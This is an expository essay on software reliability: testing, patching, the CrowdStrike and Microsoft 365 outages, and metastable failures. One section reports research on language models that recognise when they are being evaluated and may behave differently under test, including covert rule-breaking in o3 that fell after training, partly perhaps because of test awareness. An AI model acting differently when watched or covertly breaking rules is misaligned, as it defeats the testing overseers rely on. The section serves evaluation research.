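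Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that cautious attempts to assess safety from incomplete failure logs could still produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. They considered a safety monitor that decides whether to interrupt a self-driving car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by allowing a dangerous movement, and a log may record a failure without identifying its type. Even with a detailed log, a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

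### Simple tests that would have prevented severe failures

The best evidence that testing can still be useful for a large, complex service comes from Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used distributed data systems: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop file system, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users.

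In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the software detected an error that need not have been serious and then handled it wrongly. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the underlying faults in 58 percent of the catastrophic failures. In 35 percent, the mistakes were elementary: the error-handling code was empty or only logged a message, shut down the whole cluster in response to too broad a class of errors, or contained a note such as "TODO" where a programmer had meant to finish the work. One such note contributed to a failure on a cluster of 4,000 machines.

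Although the systems were large, three machines or fewer were enough to reproduce 98 percent of the failures, and a unit test could reproduce 77 percent. Yuan and colleagues wrote a program called Aspirator that searches code for the three elementary mistakes. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine distributed systems, and developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these.

These results are compatible with Butler and Finelli's statistics. A clean run of random tests provides little evidence about rare failures, but a programmer who knows the code and suspects a particular piece of it can run that piece directly instead of waiting years for the error that would normally trigger it. Such a test is very good at finding a fault in the code it runs, but it doesn't show much about how often the rest of the system will fail.

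These findings have limits, partly because a simple test is easier to describe after a failure than to think of beforehand. HBase supplied 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures, so its developers' habits strongly affect the percentages. The sample came from bug databases, where users are less likely to report configuration mistakes. Simple tests would not have caught about two fifths of the catastrophic failures. Still, the developers of these mature systems already used unit tests and bug-finding tools, and basic checks were missing from the very code meant to keep failures from spreading.

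### Fault injection and staged rollout

Error-handling code seldom runs, so ordinary use provides little evidence about it. Engineers can get that evidence through fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault and watching how the system responds. They may disconnect a machine, delay messages or make a disk report an error. Some do this in live services as well as in test copies. Netflix, for example, wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's own servers at random.

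Failures that need several events are hard to find by random injection. Yuan and colleagues found that 77 percent of their failures required more than one event, and that the order mattered in 88 percent of those. They sorted the events into nine types, such as starting a service, writing a file or losing contact with a machine. Nine types give 729 possible sequences of three, and the number grows when the tester must also choose which machine to disconnect or which file to write. Some of the developers had used error-injection tools and still missed these failures. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommended starting from a piece of error-handling code and working backwards to a test that reaches it.

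Staged rollout sends a small share of real customers' requests to a new version. This limits the harm from failures and avoids many of the differences between a test and normal use. If the shop sends 1 percent of ten million requests to a new version that fails on one request in 10,000, engineers should see about ten failures. They can then return everyone to the old version.

A statistical argument also supports widening a release slowly. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which the developers of a self-driving car make a cautious prediction for a limited period, drive for that period and use the result to extend the prediction. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion who has seen 1,000 hours without failure should put the probability of another 100 at 91 percent, which may make them an acceptable next step. But the chance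 of reaching 10,000 hours without failure is still only one in ten, however many steps the developers take. Going slowly keeps fewer vehicles on the road if the failure comes early, but does not prevent it.

A small trial misses faults that appear only at a larger scale. Suppose the shop has 100 servers sharing a database that accepts at most 600 connections. Each server normally opens five, but a mistake in the new version makes it open eight. With one updated server, the total rises from 500 to 503, and nothing goes wrong. With 33 updated servers it is 599. The 34th takes it to 602, and the database begins refusing connections from old and new servers alike. Engineers could have run the first stage for a year without seeing a failed order. They could have caught the fault by watching the number of connections, or by testing the new version on 100 servers that customers weren't using.

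Yuan and colleagues found one failure of this kind, in which the number of connections to Redis exceeded an operating-system limit and the whole cluster stopped responding. It was the only one of the 198 failures they studied that needed more than 1,024 machines to reproduce. That rarity supports the use of small trials, though the sample covered bugs in five programs and not overloads caused by whole services interacting.

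### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question safely many times and then harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this with 313 harmful requests that used no special tricks to get round a model's safety training. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each. When it gave 10,000 answers to each, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. In a system that handles a million requests a day, a failure with a probability of one in a million happens about once a day.

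If a model gives 500 answers to a request and none is harmful, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 0.6 percent on the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities near 0.01 percent from the same number of samples. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. If the original model would give a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered copy gives it once in ten, each appearance counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. This method, called importance sampling, requires access to the model's internals, so someone who can only send the model questions cannot use it. Each estimate also applied only to a specific wording of the request, and harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude.

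Developers also need to know how a model might respond to requests that nobody has tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability p that a model would respond to each request in a test set with the unwanted behaviour. They converted each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and looked at the ten highest. Above a certain point, the expected highest score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger set.

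Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. A developer could use such forecasts to learn that a release is likely to produce a behaviour that never appeared in testing. The method provides more information than counting failures, because a probability of 1 percent is more informative than a single safe answer. But it is still extrapolation, and the largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the tests. Both sets of requests came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their requests, as people trying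 to misuse a model will.

Test results are also less reliable if a system can detect that it is being tested. Conventional software can do this if someone programs it to, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only then. A trained model can learn the differences between tests and real use without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) measured how well models distinguish tests from real conversations and tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. More capable models will probably be at least as good at this.

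It matters if a model recognises a test and behaves differently as a result. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, they found that it made covert actions less common, so they could not rule it out as a partial cause of the improvement.

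Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests but behaves well on 9,900 of them because it recognises them as tests. Only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.03 percent to 3 percent. The testers do not know which 100 those are, or even that there are so few. Building tests from records of real use, as Jones and colleagues suggest for other reasons, should make the tests harder to recognise.

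## Does repeated patching make a system steadily safer?

Testing never finds every fault in a large program, so developers go on repairing it after release. Some repairs fix only part of a fault, and others break something that used to work, which programmers call a regression. A program with 100 faults may therefore still have faults after 100 repairs.

### How many repairs a program needs

Suppose a program starts with N faults, and each repair removes one fault but introduces r new ones on average. The first N repairs introduce rN new faults. Repairing those introduces r²N more, and so on, so the expected total number of repairs is N(1 + r + r² + …). If r is below 1, this sum equals N/(1 − r). A program that starts with 100 faults would need about 118 repairs when r is 0.15, 200 when it is 0.5, and 1,000 when it is 0.9. If r is 1, each repair on average introduces as many faults as it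 removes, and the expected number of repairs is infinite. If r is above 1, the number of faults tends to grow as developers make repairs.

Most estimates of r are well below 0.5. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) cites a finding that one in seven corrections is itself faulty. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled fixes for post-release bugs in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system, and found that at least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. An incorrect fix needs another repair, whether it leaves the old fault in place or adds a new one. At these rates, 100 faults would take between 117 and 132 repairs.

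Fixes are incorrect more often when the fault involves interaction. Yin and colleagues found that 39 percent of fixes were incorrect for concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another. Royce had trouble with timing for much the same reason. Developers who had never worked on the relevant files made 27 percent of the incorrect fixes, but this is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the correct fixes they made.

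The risk that a repair introduces a new defect also depends on the quality of the code. A practitioner's article, *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), quotes the software researcher Capers Jones's estimate that this happens in about 7 percent of repairs, and in more than 20 percent in very complex and poorly structured programs. The model keeps r constant, but r will tend to rise as a program ages if Lehman was right that programs grow more complex unless someone works to prevent it.

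The model also treats repairs as independent, so when r is 0.15 and a bad repair adds one fault, the chance of three bad repairs in a row is about one in 300. In real code, if one programmer repairs a part badly, the next may well do so too. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues studied cases in which repairing one regression caused another, whose repair could cause a third.

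More seriously, the model ignores the faults that developers introduce when they add features. Suppose new features bring in 20 faults a month and the team makes 25 repairs. If r is 0.15, the repairs remove a net 21.25 faults and the total falls slowly, but if r is 0.25, they remove only 18.75 and the total rises. A program in active development can therefore accumulate faults even when r is far below 1. The model also assumes that people can count and locate faults, which is harder in a machine-learning model that developers repair by further training.

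### Which faults are worth repairing?

The model counts every fault equally, but some faults cause far more trouble than others. Edward Adams's 1984 data on large systems cover nine widely used IBM products, including operating systems and compilers. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces the figures, which are averaged here over the nine products.

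| How often one user would meet the fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| Once in 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| Once in 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| Once in 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| Once in 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| Once in 16 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| Once in 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| Once in 1.6 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

Repairing the most frequent 1.4 percent of faults would prevent 53.7 percent of failures, while repairing the rarest 61.6 percent would prevent 2.9 percent. This pattern was almost the same in all nine products.

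A repair can do more harm than good if the fault it removes is rare. A fault drawn at random from the table causes one user about 0.0084 failures a year, or one in roughly 120 years. If new faults resemble old ones and r is 0.15, each repair adds an average of 0.15 × 0.0084, or about 0.0013 failures a year. Repairing a fault that appears once in 5,000 years removes only 0.0002 failures a year, so the repair causes about six times as many failures as it prevents. The break-even point is a fault that appears about once in 800 years, and more than half of the faults in Adams's data are rarer than that. The number of users does not change this comparison, because it multiplies the failures prevented and the failures caused equally.

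Adams reached a similar conclusion about preventive repair, in which users install fixes before a fault has troubled them. Most of the benefit came from fixing a small number of frequent faults that people found early in a product's life. Once a product had been in use long enough, the typical user did better to install a fix only after the fault appeared.

The published accounts of Adams's work are hard to reconcile. Cobb and Mills write that Adams traced most failures to earlier attempts at repair. Yet in the repair model, repairs introduce a share r of all faults, so if one correction in seven is faulty, repairs should account for only a seventh of the faults. Both accounts could be true if faults introduced by repairs cause failures much more often than other faults do. That would make the argument against repairing rare faults even stronger.

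That argument does not apply to security, however, because Adams's frequencies describe users who meet faults by accident. An attacker who learns that a program fails under a very unusual combination of conditions will create those conditions on purpose. A fault that no ordinary user would meet in 5,000 years can therefore do damage the day after an attacker learns of it.

### Do vulnerabilities run out?

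A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit. Patching helps most if it leaves noticeably fewer vulnerabilities to find. If people keep finding them in a program at a constant rate, fixing one leaves attackers about as likely as before to find another. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate using the available data, and doubted that the effort spent finding vulnerabilities had improved software much.

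In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter looked for a decline in vulnerability reports for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. They searched old versions of the code by hand to find when each vulnerability first appeared, which Rescorla's database did not reliably record. Between May 1998 and November 2005, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which were already in the version released at the start. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a larger drop than chance would easily explain.

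The decline was slow. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old vulnerabilities. Only one of seven statistical models fitted the data acceptably, and it estimated that about a third of the old vulnerabilities were still undiscovered after seven and a half years. OpenBSD was also a favourable case, because its developers cared about security and its code changed little. At least 61 percent of the code in the final version was the same as at the start.

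*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of the web browser Firefox. In both programs, the number of vulnerabilities per line of code fell over time, but in newly written code it fluctuated without steadily improving. Patching was removing vulnerabilities from old code, but developers were not reliably writing safer new code. The most recent versions also look better than they are, because people have had less time to find their vulnerabilities.

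Neither study could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. If they had lost interest in OpenBSD's older code halfway through the first study, reports would have fallen even if nobody had patched anything.

### Fast patches, tested patches and rollback

According to a 2026 column in *Observer*, companies must choose between installing each security fix quickly and testing it fully first. A quick installation closes a known hole, but the untested fix may break the company's systems. Full testing leaves the hole open for longer, and attackers may start to exploit some flaws within days of their disclosure.

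Suppose the online shop receives a patch for its web server. Installing it today carries a 10 percent chance of an outage that would cost £20,000. Five days of testing would cut that chance to 2 percent, saving £1,600 on average. A break-in would cost £100,000. If attackers have a 1 percent chance of getting in on each day of delay, waiting five days costs about £5,000 on average, and the shop should install the patch now. If the daily chance is 0.1 percent, waiting costs about £500, and it should test first. But the shop does not know the daily chance of a break-in, which may also jump when the patch comes out, because attackers can compare the new code with the old to find the hole. A staged rollout is a compromise, since the servers that have not yet received the patch remain exposed.

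Rollback makes it less risky to install a patch quickly, but it also brings back the security hole that the patch fixed. The earlier version may also be unable to read orders that the new version stored in a new format. Customers will keep any refunds that the new version paid by mistake. Rollback also fails if a computer isn't working well enough to receive the earlier version, as happened with millions of computers in July 2024.

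### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike is a security company whose Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. The part that runs on each Windows computer, called the sensor, works partly inside the kernel, where a serious error can stop the whole machine. Between releases of new sensor code, the company sends out files of patterns that describe attacks, so that the sensor can detect new attacks without a change to its code.

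CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a sensor version released in February 2024, which could look for attacks that misuse the ways Windows programs communicate with one another. The definition of the new type of pattern had 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to the component that compared patterns with activity on the computer. The component did not check that a value existed before reading it. This was a latent defect, a fault that does no visible harm until particular conditions occur together, in this case when a pattern required the 21st value.

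CrowdStrike's tests never required the sensor to read a value in the 21st field, because all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there, which matches any value. The new pattern type also passed a stress test. CrowdStrike then sent customers several sets of patterns, but those had wildcards in the 21st field too, so months of successful use provided no evidence that the sensor could read a value there.

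On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator first checked them against the definition with 21 fields and found nothing wrong. The next time Windows notified a sensor of communication between programs, the sensor looked for the 21st value, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed the computer. More than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

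CrowdStrike could stop sending the file, but that did not help the computers that already had it. The sensor starts early in the Windows startup process to catch attacks that begin before other programs are running. An affected computer restarted, loaded the sensor and the faulty file, and often crashed again before it could download a correction. Technicians had to start many machines in a special recovery mode and delete the file by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of Windows sensors online was back to over 97 percent of its earlier level by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July.

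Ordinary methods would have prevented the failure. A single test with a specific value in the 21st field would have exposed the fault, as would a check that the two field counts matched. A staged rollout would have limited the damage, because the first few computers would have crashed almost at once, but CrowdStrike had not staged these files. The failure is therefore only weak evidence that testing cannot catch the faults in such software. It is better evidence that companies may test code more strictly than the data that controls it. CrowdStrike points out that the files contain configuration data, not code, but they still crashed the computers.

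The failure also shows a weakness in the repair model. The July update activated a fault that had been in the sensor's code since February and added no new ones, so a count of the code's faults would have been the same before and after the failure.

CrowdStrike repaired more than the original fault. On the day of the failure, it developed a check on the number of fields and used it to confirm that no other type of pattern had the same mismatch. It later added tests with specific values for every field, began sending out the files in stages, and gave customers more control over when to install them. A company that repairs a whole class of faults gets much more from each failure than the model allows, since one repair can remove many faults or prevent future ones.

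### The surge in vulnerabilities in 2026

In 2026, AI models began finding far more vulnerabilities. *Observer* reports that Microsoft's November security release addressed 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 a year earlier. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* gives October figures of about 1,400 and 170. The total for the two months rose about elevenfold. The security research firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 vulnerabilities published across the industry in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, and its researcher Josh Bressers attributed most of the increase to AI.

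Microsoft's software can hardly have become eleven times worse in a year. Most of these flaws were probably there already, and earlier counts were low because people had limited means of finding them. This is a reason for caution about the decline in OpenBSD's reports, because a better search might have found many more vulnerabilities in the same code.

If r stays well below 1, finding flaws faster should make software safer in the long run, but it immediately leads to many more changes. If each of the 1,235 flaws needed one repair and 15 percent of the repairs went wrong, there would be about 185 bad repairs in a month, compared with nine in November 2025. Engineers also have less time to test each repair, which could raise r. AI could lower it if developers use AI to check repairs as well as to find flaws. It is unclear which effect will be larger.

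In October, researchers using AI disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70 percent of websites use. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that on 21 October the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to patch the flaws immediately or, if they could not, to take the affected systems offline. The agencies in effect put speed ahead of testing.

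On 17 November, the NSA's internal network, which staff use to share classified information, went offline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the PHP patching, which he said had caused some systems "to not come back up when you patch them as expected". The agency described the incident as a temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance. After the network returned, the NSA continued to stagger staff arrivals amid fears that it could not handle everyone signing on at once. Clayton's account does not establish what went wrong. The patch itself may have been faulty, or restarting the systems may have exposed an older problem.

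The outage came at the end of a week in which several large organisations had failures, and hurried patches do not appear to explain them all. The air traffic failure on 13 November, which led the Federal Aviation Administration to halt takeoffs across the United States, involved network hardware. According to CBS News, routine telecommunications work set off more traffic than older routers could handle. *Observer* cites the Transportation Department's explanation that a router installed during the replacement of copper lines with fibre had flooded the network. Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributed its 365 outage to a fault from an earlier capacity upgrade that surfaced after a later network change.

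WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the failures "completely unrelated" and said they had different causes. On the same day, Senator Mark Warner said that AI was putting companies and agencies under enormous pressure to patch many systems at once. Both could be right, because failures with different technical causes may still have happened partly because similar pressure left engineers too little time. Showing this would require evidence that the affected organisations had tested less than usual. The *Observer* columnist, who works with technology executives, suspects that pressure contributed to some of the outages but has no inside knowledge of them. The timing alone is weak evidence, since large systems fail often and reporters pay more attention to new outages when several have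 just been in the news.

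## Why can systems that route around failures fail more widely?

Testing and patching never remove every fault, and hardware breaks too, so engineers design large services to keep working when some parts fail. One method is the retry. If the online shop's program requests a price from the courier's computer and gets no answer within a set time, called the timeout, it sends the request again. Load balancing spreads incoming requests over several servers so that none has far more work than the others. Failover moves work from a part that has stopped responding to one that still works.

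Retries and failover usually help. A second request often succeeds when the first is lost, and customers may never notice that a server has failed. But retries add requests, and failover concentrates requests on fewer machines, so both increase the load on the parts that still work.

Suppose the shop has ten servers that can each handle 100 requests a second, and 850 requests arrive every second. The load balancer gives each server 85. If one server fails, the other nine get about 94 each, and customers notice nothing. If two fail, the other eight get about 106 each, which is more than they can handle. If overloaded servers stop responding, the load balancer sends their requests to the remaining servers, which then fail even faster. The shop loses all ten servers even though the load balancer met its specification throughout. Without failover, it would have lost two servers and a fifth of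 its requests.

### Stable, vulnerable and metastable states

An online shop may stay offline after engineers repair its broken servers, because thousands of customers reloading the page keep it overloaded. In a metastable failure like this, the system's own feedback keeps the failure going after the event that triggered it has ended. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) extends a framework that Bronson and colleagues based on failures at Facebook, and describes three states. In the stable state, the load is low enough for the system to recover by itself from a temporary overload. In the vulnerable state, the system works normally, but a temporary overload could push it into a lasting failure. In the metastable state, the overload continues and the system does very little useful work.

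A trigger starts the failure by raising the load or reducing capacity, and a sustaining effect keeps it going. Retries sustain a failure by adding load, but other effects can do so by keeping capacity low. Huang and colleagues describe a failure at Twitter in which garbage collection, the work a program does to free memory it no longer needs, had this effect.

Their simplest example is a database behind a cache, a fast store that keeps copies of earlier answers. The database can handle 300 requests a second. If the cache answers 90 percent of requests, the service can handle 3,000 a second, because only one in ten reaches the database. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, which is ten times its capacity. A partial failure can also overload the database. If the cache answers only 80 percent of requests, the database receives 600 a second, twice what it can handle.

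Restarting the cache may not end the failure. An empty cache fills only as the database supplies answers. If most answers arrive after the program has stopped waiting, the cache stays nearly empty and the database stays overloaded.

Operators run services in the vulnerable state on purpose because it is much cheaper. Without the cache, this service would have to turn away nine tenths of its requests or buy ten times as much database capacity. Huang and colleagues point out that vulnerability is a matter of degree, since the outcome also depends on the trigger's size and duration. Nobody can calculate all of this for a large system, so operators make a best guess about how much vulnerability to accept. Tests at normal load do not help them much, because a vulnerable system handles normal load well.

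### Parts that are stable alone

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a retry storm, a metastable failure sustained by retries. The server can handle 35 messages per time step, and clients send 30 new requests per step. A program called the retrier, which stands in for the clients' software, forwards each request to the server and resends it every four steps until the server acknowledges it.

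The simulation was run without a surge in requests, with a small surge and with a large one. The system recovered from the small surge, but after the large one, the number of unanswered requests kept growing and useful work collapsed, even though clients had gone back to sending 30 requests per step.

A rough calculation shows why the length of the surge matters. The server can handle 35 messages per step and normally receives 30 new requests. If 65 requests arrive per step for two steps, the server falls behind by 60, then catches up by five per step and clears the queue in 12 steps. If the surge lasts ten steps, the queue reaches 300 even before counting retries, and a new request waits more than eight steps for its answer. By then the retrier has sent it three times, so even at the normal rate, 30 new requests per step become about 90 messages. The queue and the wait keep growing, which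 causes more retries, and the server wastes much of its capacity on copies of requests it has already answered.

Each part is stable by itself. The server clears any queue if it receives fewer than 35 messages per step, and the retrier's list of unanswered requests shrinks if useful acknowledgements arrive faster than new requests. An engineer could test or even prove both properties separately and still not know that the combination can fail.

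Farahbakhsh and colleagues make this precise with a potential function, a number that is zero when a part is in a good state and positive otherwise. For a server with Q messages in its queue, the potential is max(0, Q − 35). A part's actions never raise its own potential, but they may raise another part's potential or keep it from falling. For example, retries can raise the server's potential, and acknowledgements of repeated requests do not lower the retrier's. If such effects form a cycle, the system has what Farahbakhsh and colleagues call a metastable fault.

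Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, within their model, a metastable failure cannot happen without a metastable fault. Engineers can look for such faults by checking parts in pairs and then seeing whether the harmful effects form a cycle. If there is no cycle, they can rule out this kind of failure, but a system with a cycle may still never fail, because the outcome depends on the order in which its parts handle messages. Applying the method to a real service is much harder than applying it to a model with two parts, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues call their work a modest first step.

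Some metastable failures are not overloads. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also studied an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. Kephart and Chess had similarly warned that interacting managers might never settle.

### Metastable failures in public reports

Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports to find out how often real services fail in this way. They looked for a temporary trigger, an effect that continued after it, and typical remedies such as load shedding (deliberately refusing some requests). They found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and much smaller companies. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable.

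Engineer errors, which include faulty configurations and releases as well as latent defects, made up about 45 percent of the triggers. Load spikes contributed to about 35 percent of the incidents, and 45 percent of the incidents had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Many lasted hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

A faulty release can overload a system, and the overload can persist after engineers withdraw the release. Huang and colleagues see the root cause as a design that works well under ordinary conditions, such as a cache or a quick retry, rather than the error that triggered the overload. Every line of code in that design may be correct, so the repair model, which counts faults and subtracts repairs, cannot account for this kind of failure.

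Companies mostly write public incident reports about outages so severe that customers demand an explanation, so a retry storm that ends within a minute or a failover that worked will rarely appear in one. Many reports also lack detail, so Huang and colleagues had to rely on judgement and marked some cases as only plausible. Engineers used load shedding in more than 55 percent of the cases, but this figure is partly circular because load shedding was one of the signs the researchers looked for. The study is good evidence that metastable failures recur in severe outages at many organisations, but it cannot show what share of all failures they make up or how often retries do more harm than good.

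### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 and 13 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, could not reach their mailboxes for much of a day. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on 20 November, traces the outage to a latent defect in the gateway servers that connect users to the service, not to the capacity upgrade that early news reports blamed.

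The defect came from a fix that Microsoft began installing on these servers in July. It involved a lock, which lets only one part of a program use a shared resource at a time while the others wait. A computer with more processor cores can run more parts of a program at once, so more of them may wait for the same lock. Under heavy load, the waiting used up a server's processing power and memory until the server stopped responding.

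Microsoft had tested the gateway under heavy load, but the tests used different traffic and older hardware with fewer cores, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). A staged rollout did not expose the defect either. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the fix was rolled out worldwide over several weeks and ran for more than three months without trouble.

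IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* summarizes the final report. A routing problem in the eastern United States caused Teams requests to time out. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, Teams automatically failed over to the gateway that Exchange Online used. Nearly 14 percent of that gateway's capacity was out of service while Microsoft installed a new version of its software. Microsoft had earlier blamed the missing capacity on an unrelated problem from the day before. Spreading the same traffic over the remaining 86 percent of the servers gives each about 16 percent more work, and the gateway was now also handling Teams traffic.

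No problems were visible for about 15 hours. Then traffic in North America reached its daily peak, and the outage began at 16:20 UTC. Microsoft maintains that the combination of missing capacity, Teams traffic and peak demand was within normal limits and would have caused no harm without the defect.

As gateway servers stopped responding, the traffic management system sent their requests to the remaining servers, which then hit the same defect. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the North American servers were unresponsive. If all their traffic had gone to the other 20 percent, each server would have received five times its usual load. When North America ran out of capacity, the system redirected traffic to other regions and overloaded them too.

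Microsoft divides its network into partitions meant to keep a failure in one region from reaching others, but they did not stop one outage from spreading. In Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*, Charles Lamanna, the executive vice president who explained the outage publicly, attributes the partitions' failure to a separate issue.

Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) tracks the collapse using traffic data from broadband providers. It dates the start to 17:35 UTC, over an hour later than Microsoft does, possibly because the first errors had little effect on total traffic. Santiago and Chicago went down first. Of the 32 locations that went down, half had lost more than 50 percent of their normal traffic within 14 minutes. An hour after the collapse began, total Exchange traffic was down 84 percent.

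Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved to another gateway and recovered sooner than Exchange Online. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that Exchange Online could not do the same because of its scale. Email programs on computers and phones kept trying to connect to it. Infoblox measured connection attempts at up to 68 percent above normal and responses at about 73 percent below normal. Whenever Microsoft brought servers back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again.

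Rollback was also slow. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that Microsoft's normal tools could not quickly reverse a change made months earlier. Engineers had to write an update that restored the old code, then take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and put it back into use.

They began installing the update on groups of servers at 07:20 UTC on 13 November. The disruption ended at 16:10 UTC, almost 24 hours after it began. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), Microsoft did not declare the incident resolved until 04:15 UTC the next day.

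Infoblox calls this a metastable failure. There is good evidence of feedback, because traffic from failed servers overloaded others and waiting traffic disabled servers that had just restarted. Responses also stayed low overnight, even though fewer devices were trying to connect. However, recovery began only as engineers removed the defect from the servers, so it is unclear whether feedback alone could have kept the service down. Feedback turned an ordinary defect into a worldwide outage, but a load test on newer servers with realistic traffic would probably have found the defect.

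### Remedies for overload

Retries do much less harm if they are slow. During the Microsoft outage, mail systems held messages they could not deliver and tried again later. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft conferma* reports that Microsoft extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours, and that all queued business messages eventually arrived. Some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired.

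Exponential backoff makes a program wait longer before each retry. It might wait four seconds before the first, eight before the second and 16 before the third. In the simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, exponential backoff eliminated the failure because it gave the server time to clear its queue. However, some clients wait longer than necessary once the server has recovered.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues preferred to change the order in which the server handles requests. If it keeps original requests and retries in separate queues and handles the originals first, it does not waste capacity on requests it has already answered. A server that can handle 35 messages per step and receives 30 new requests per step can then answer every new request in time and use the remaining capacity for older ones. This removes the failure without the delays of backoff, but the server must be able to distinguish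 retries from original requests.

Limiting the number of retries is not enough to ensure that a system recovers from a temporary overload. The main example in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) is a server that can handle an average of 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry at most three times. In a simulation, the arrival rate rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5. The queue was still full 600 seconds later.

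The timeout explains why. With 100 requests in the queue, a new one waits about ten seconds, so the client gives up after nine and sends it again. Without retries, the queue would shrink by half a request a second and clear in about 200 seconds. Standard queueing models without retries do not show metastability. In those models, a queue tends to shrink if requests arrive more slowly than the server handles them, and to grow if they arrive faster.

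Alvaro and colleagues describe the system's state by the number of requests at the server and the number waiting for a retry. They use a Markov chain, a model that gives the rate at which the system moves from each state to its neighbours, and adjust those rates to match short simulations. Plotting the most likely direction of movement from each state shows a tipping point. A short queue tends to empty, but once it reaches about 65 requests and many are timing out, it tends to keep growing.

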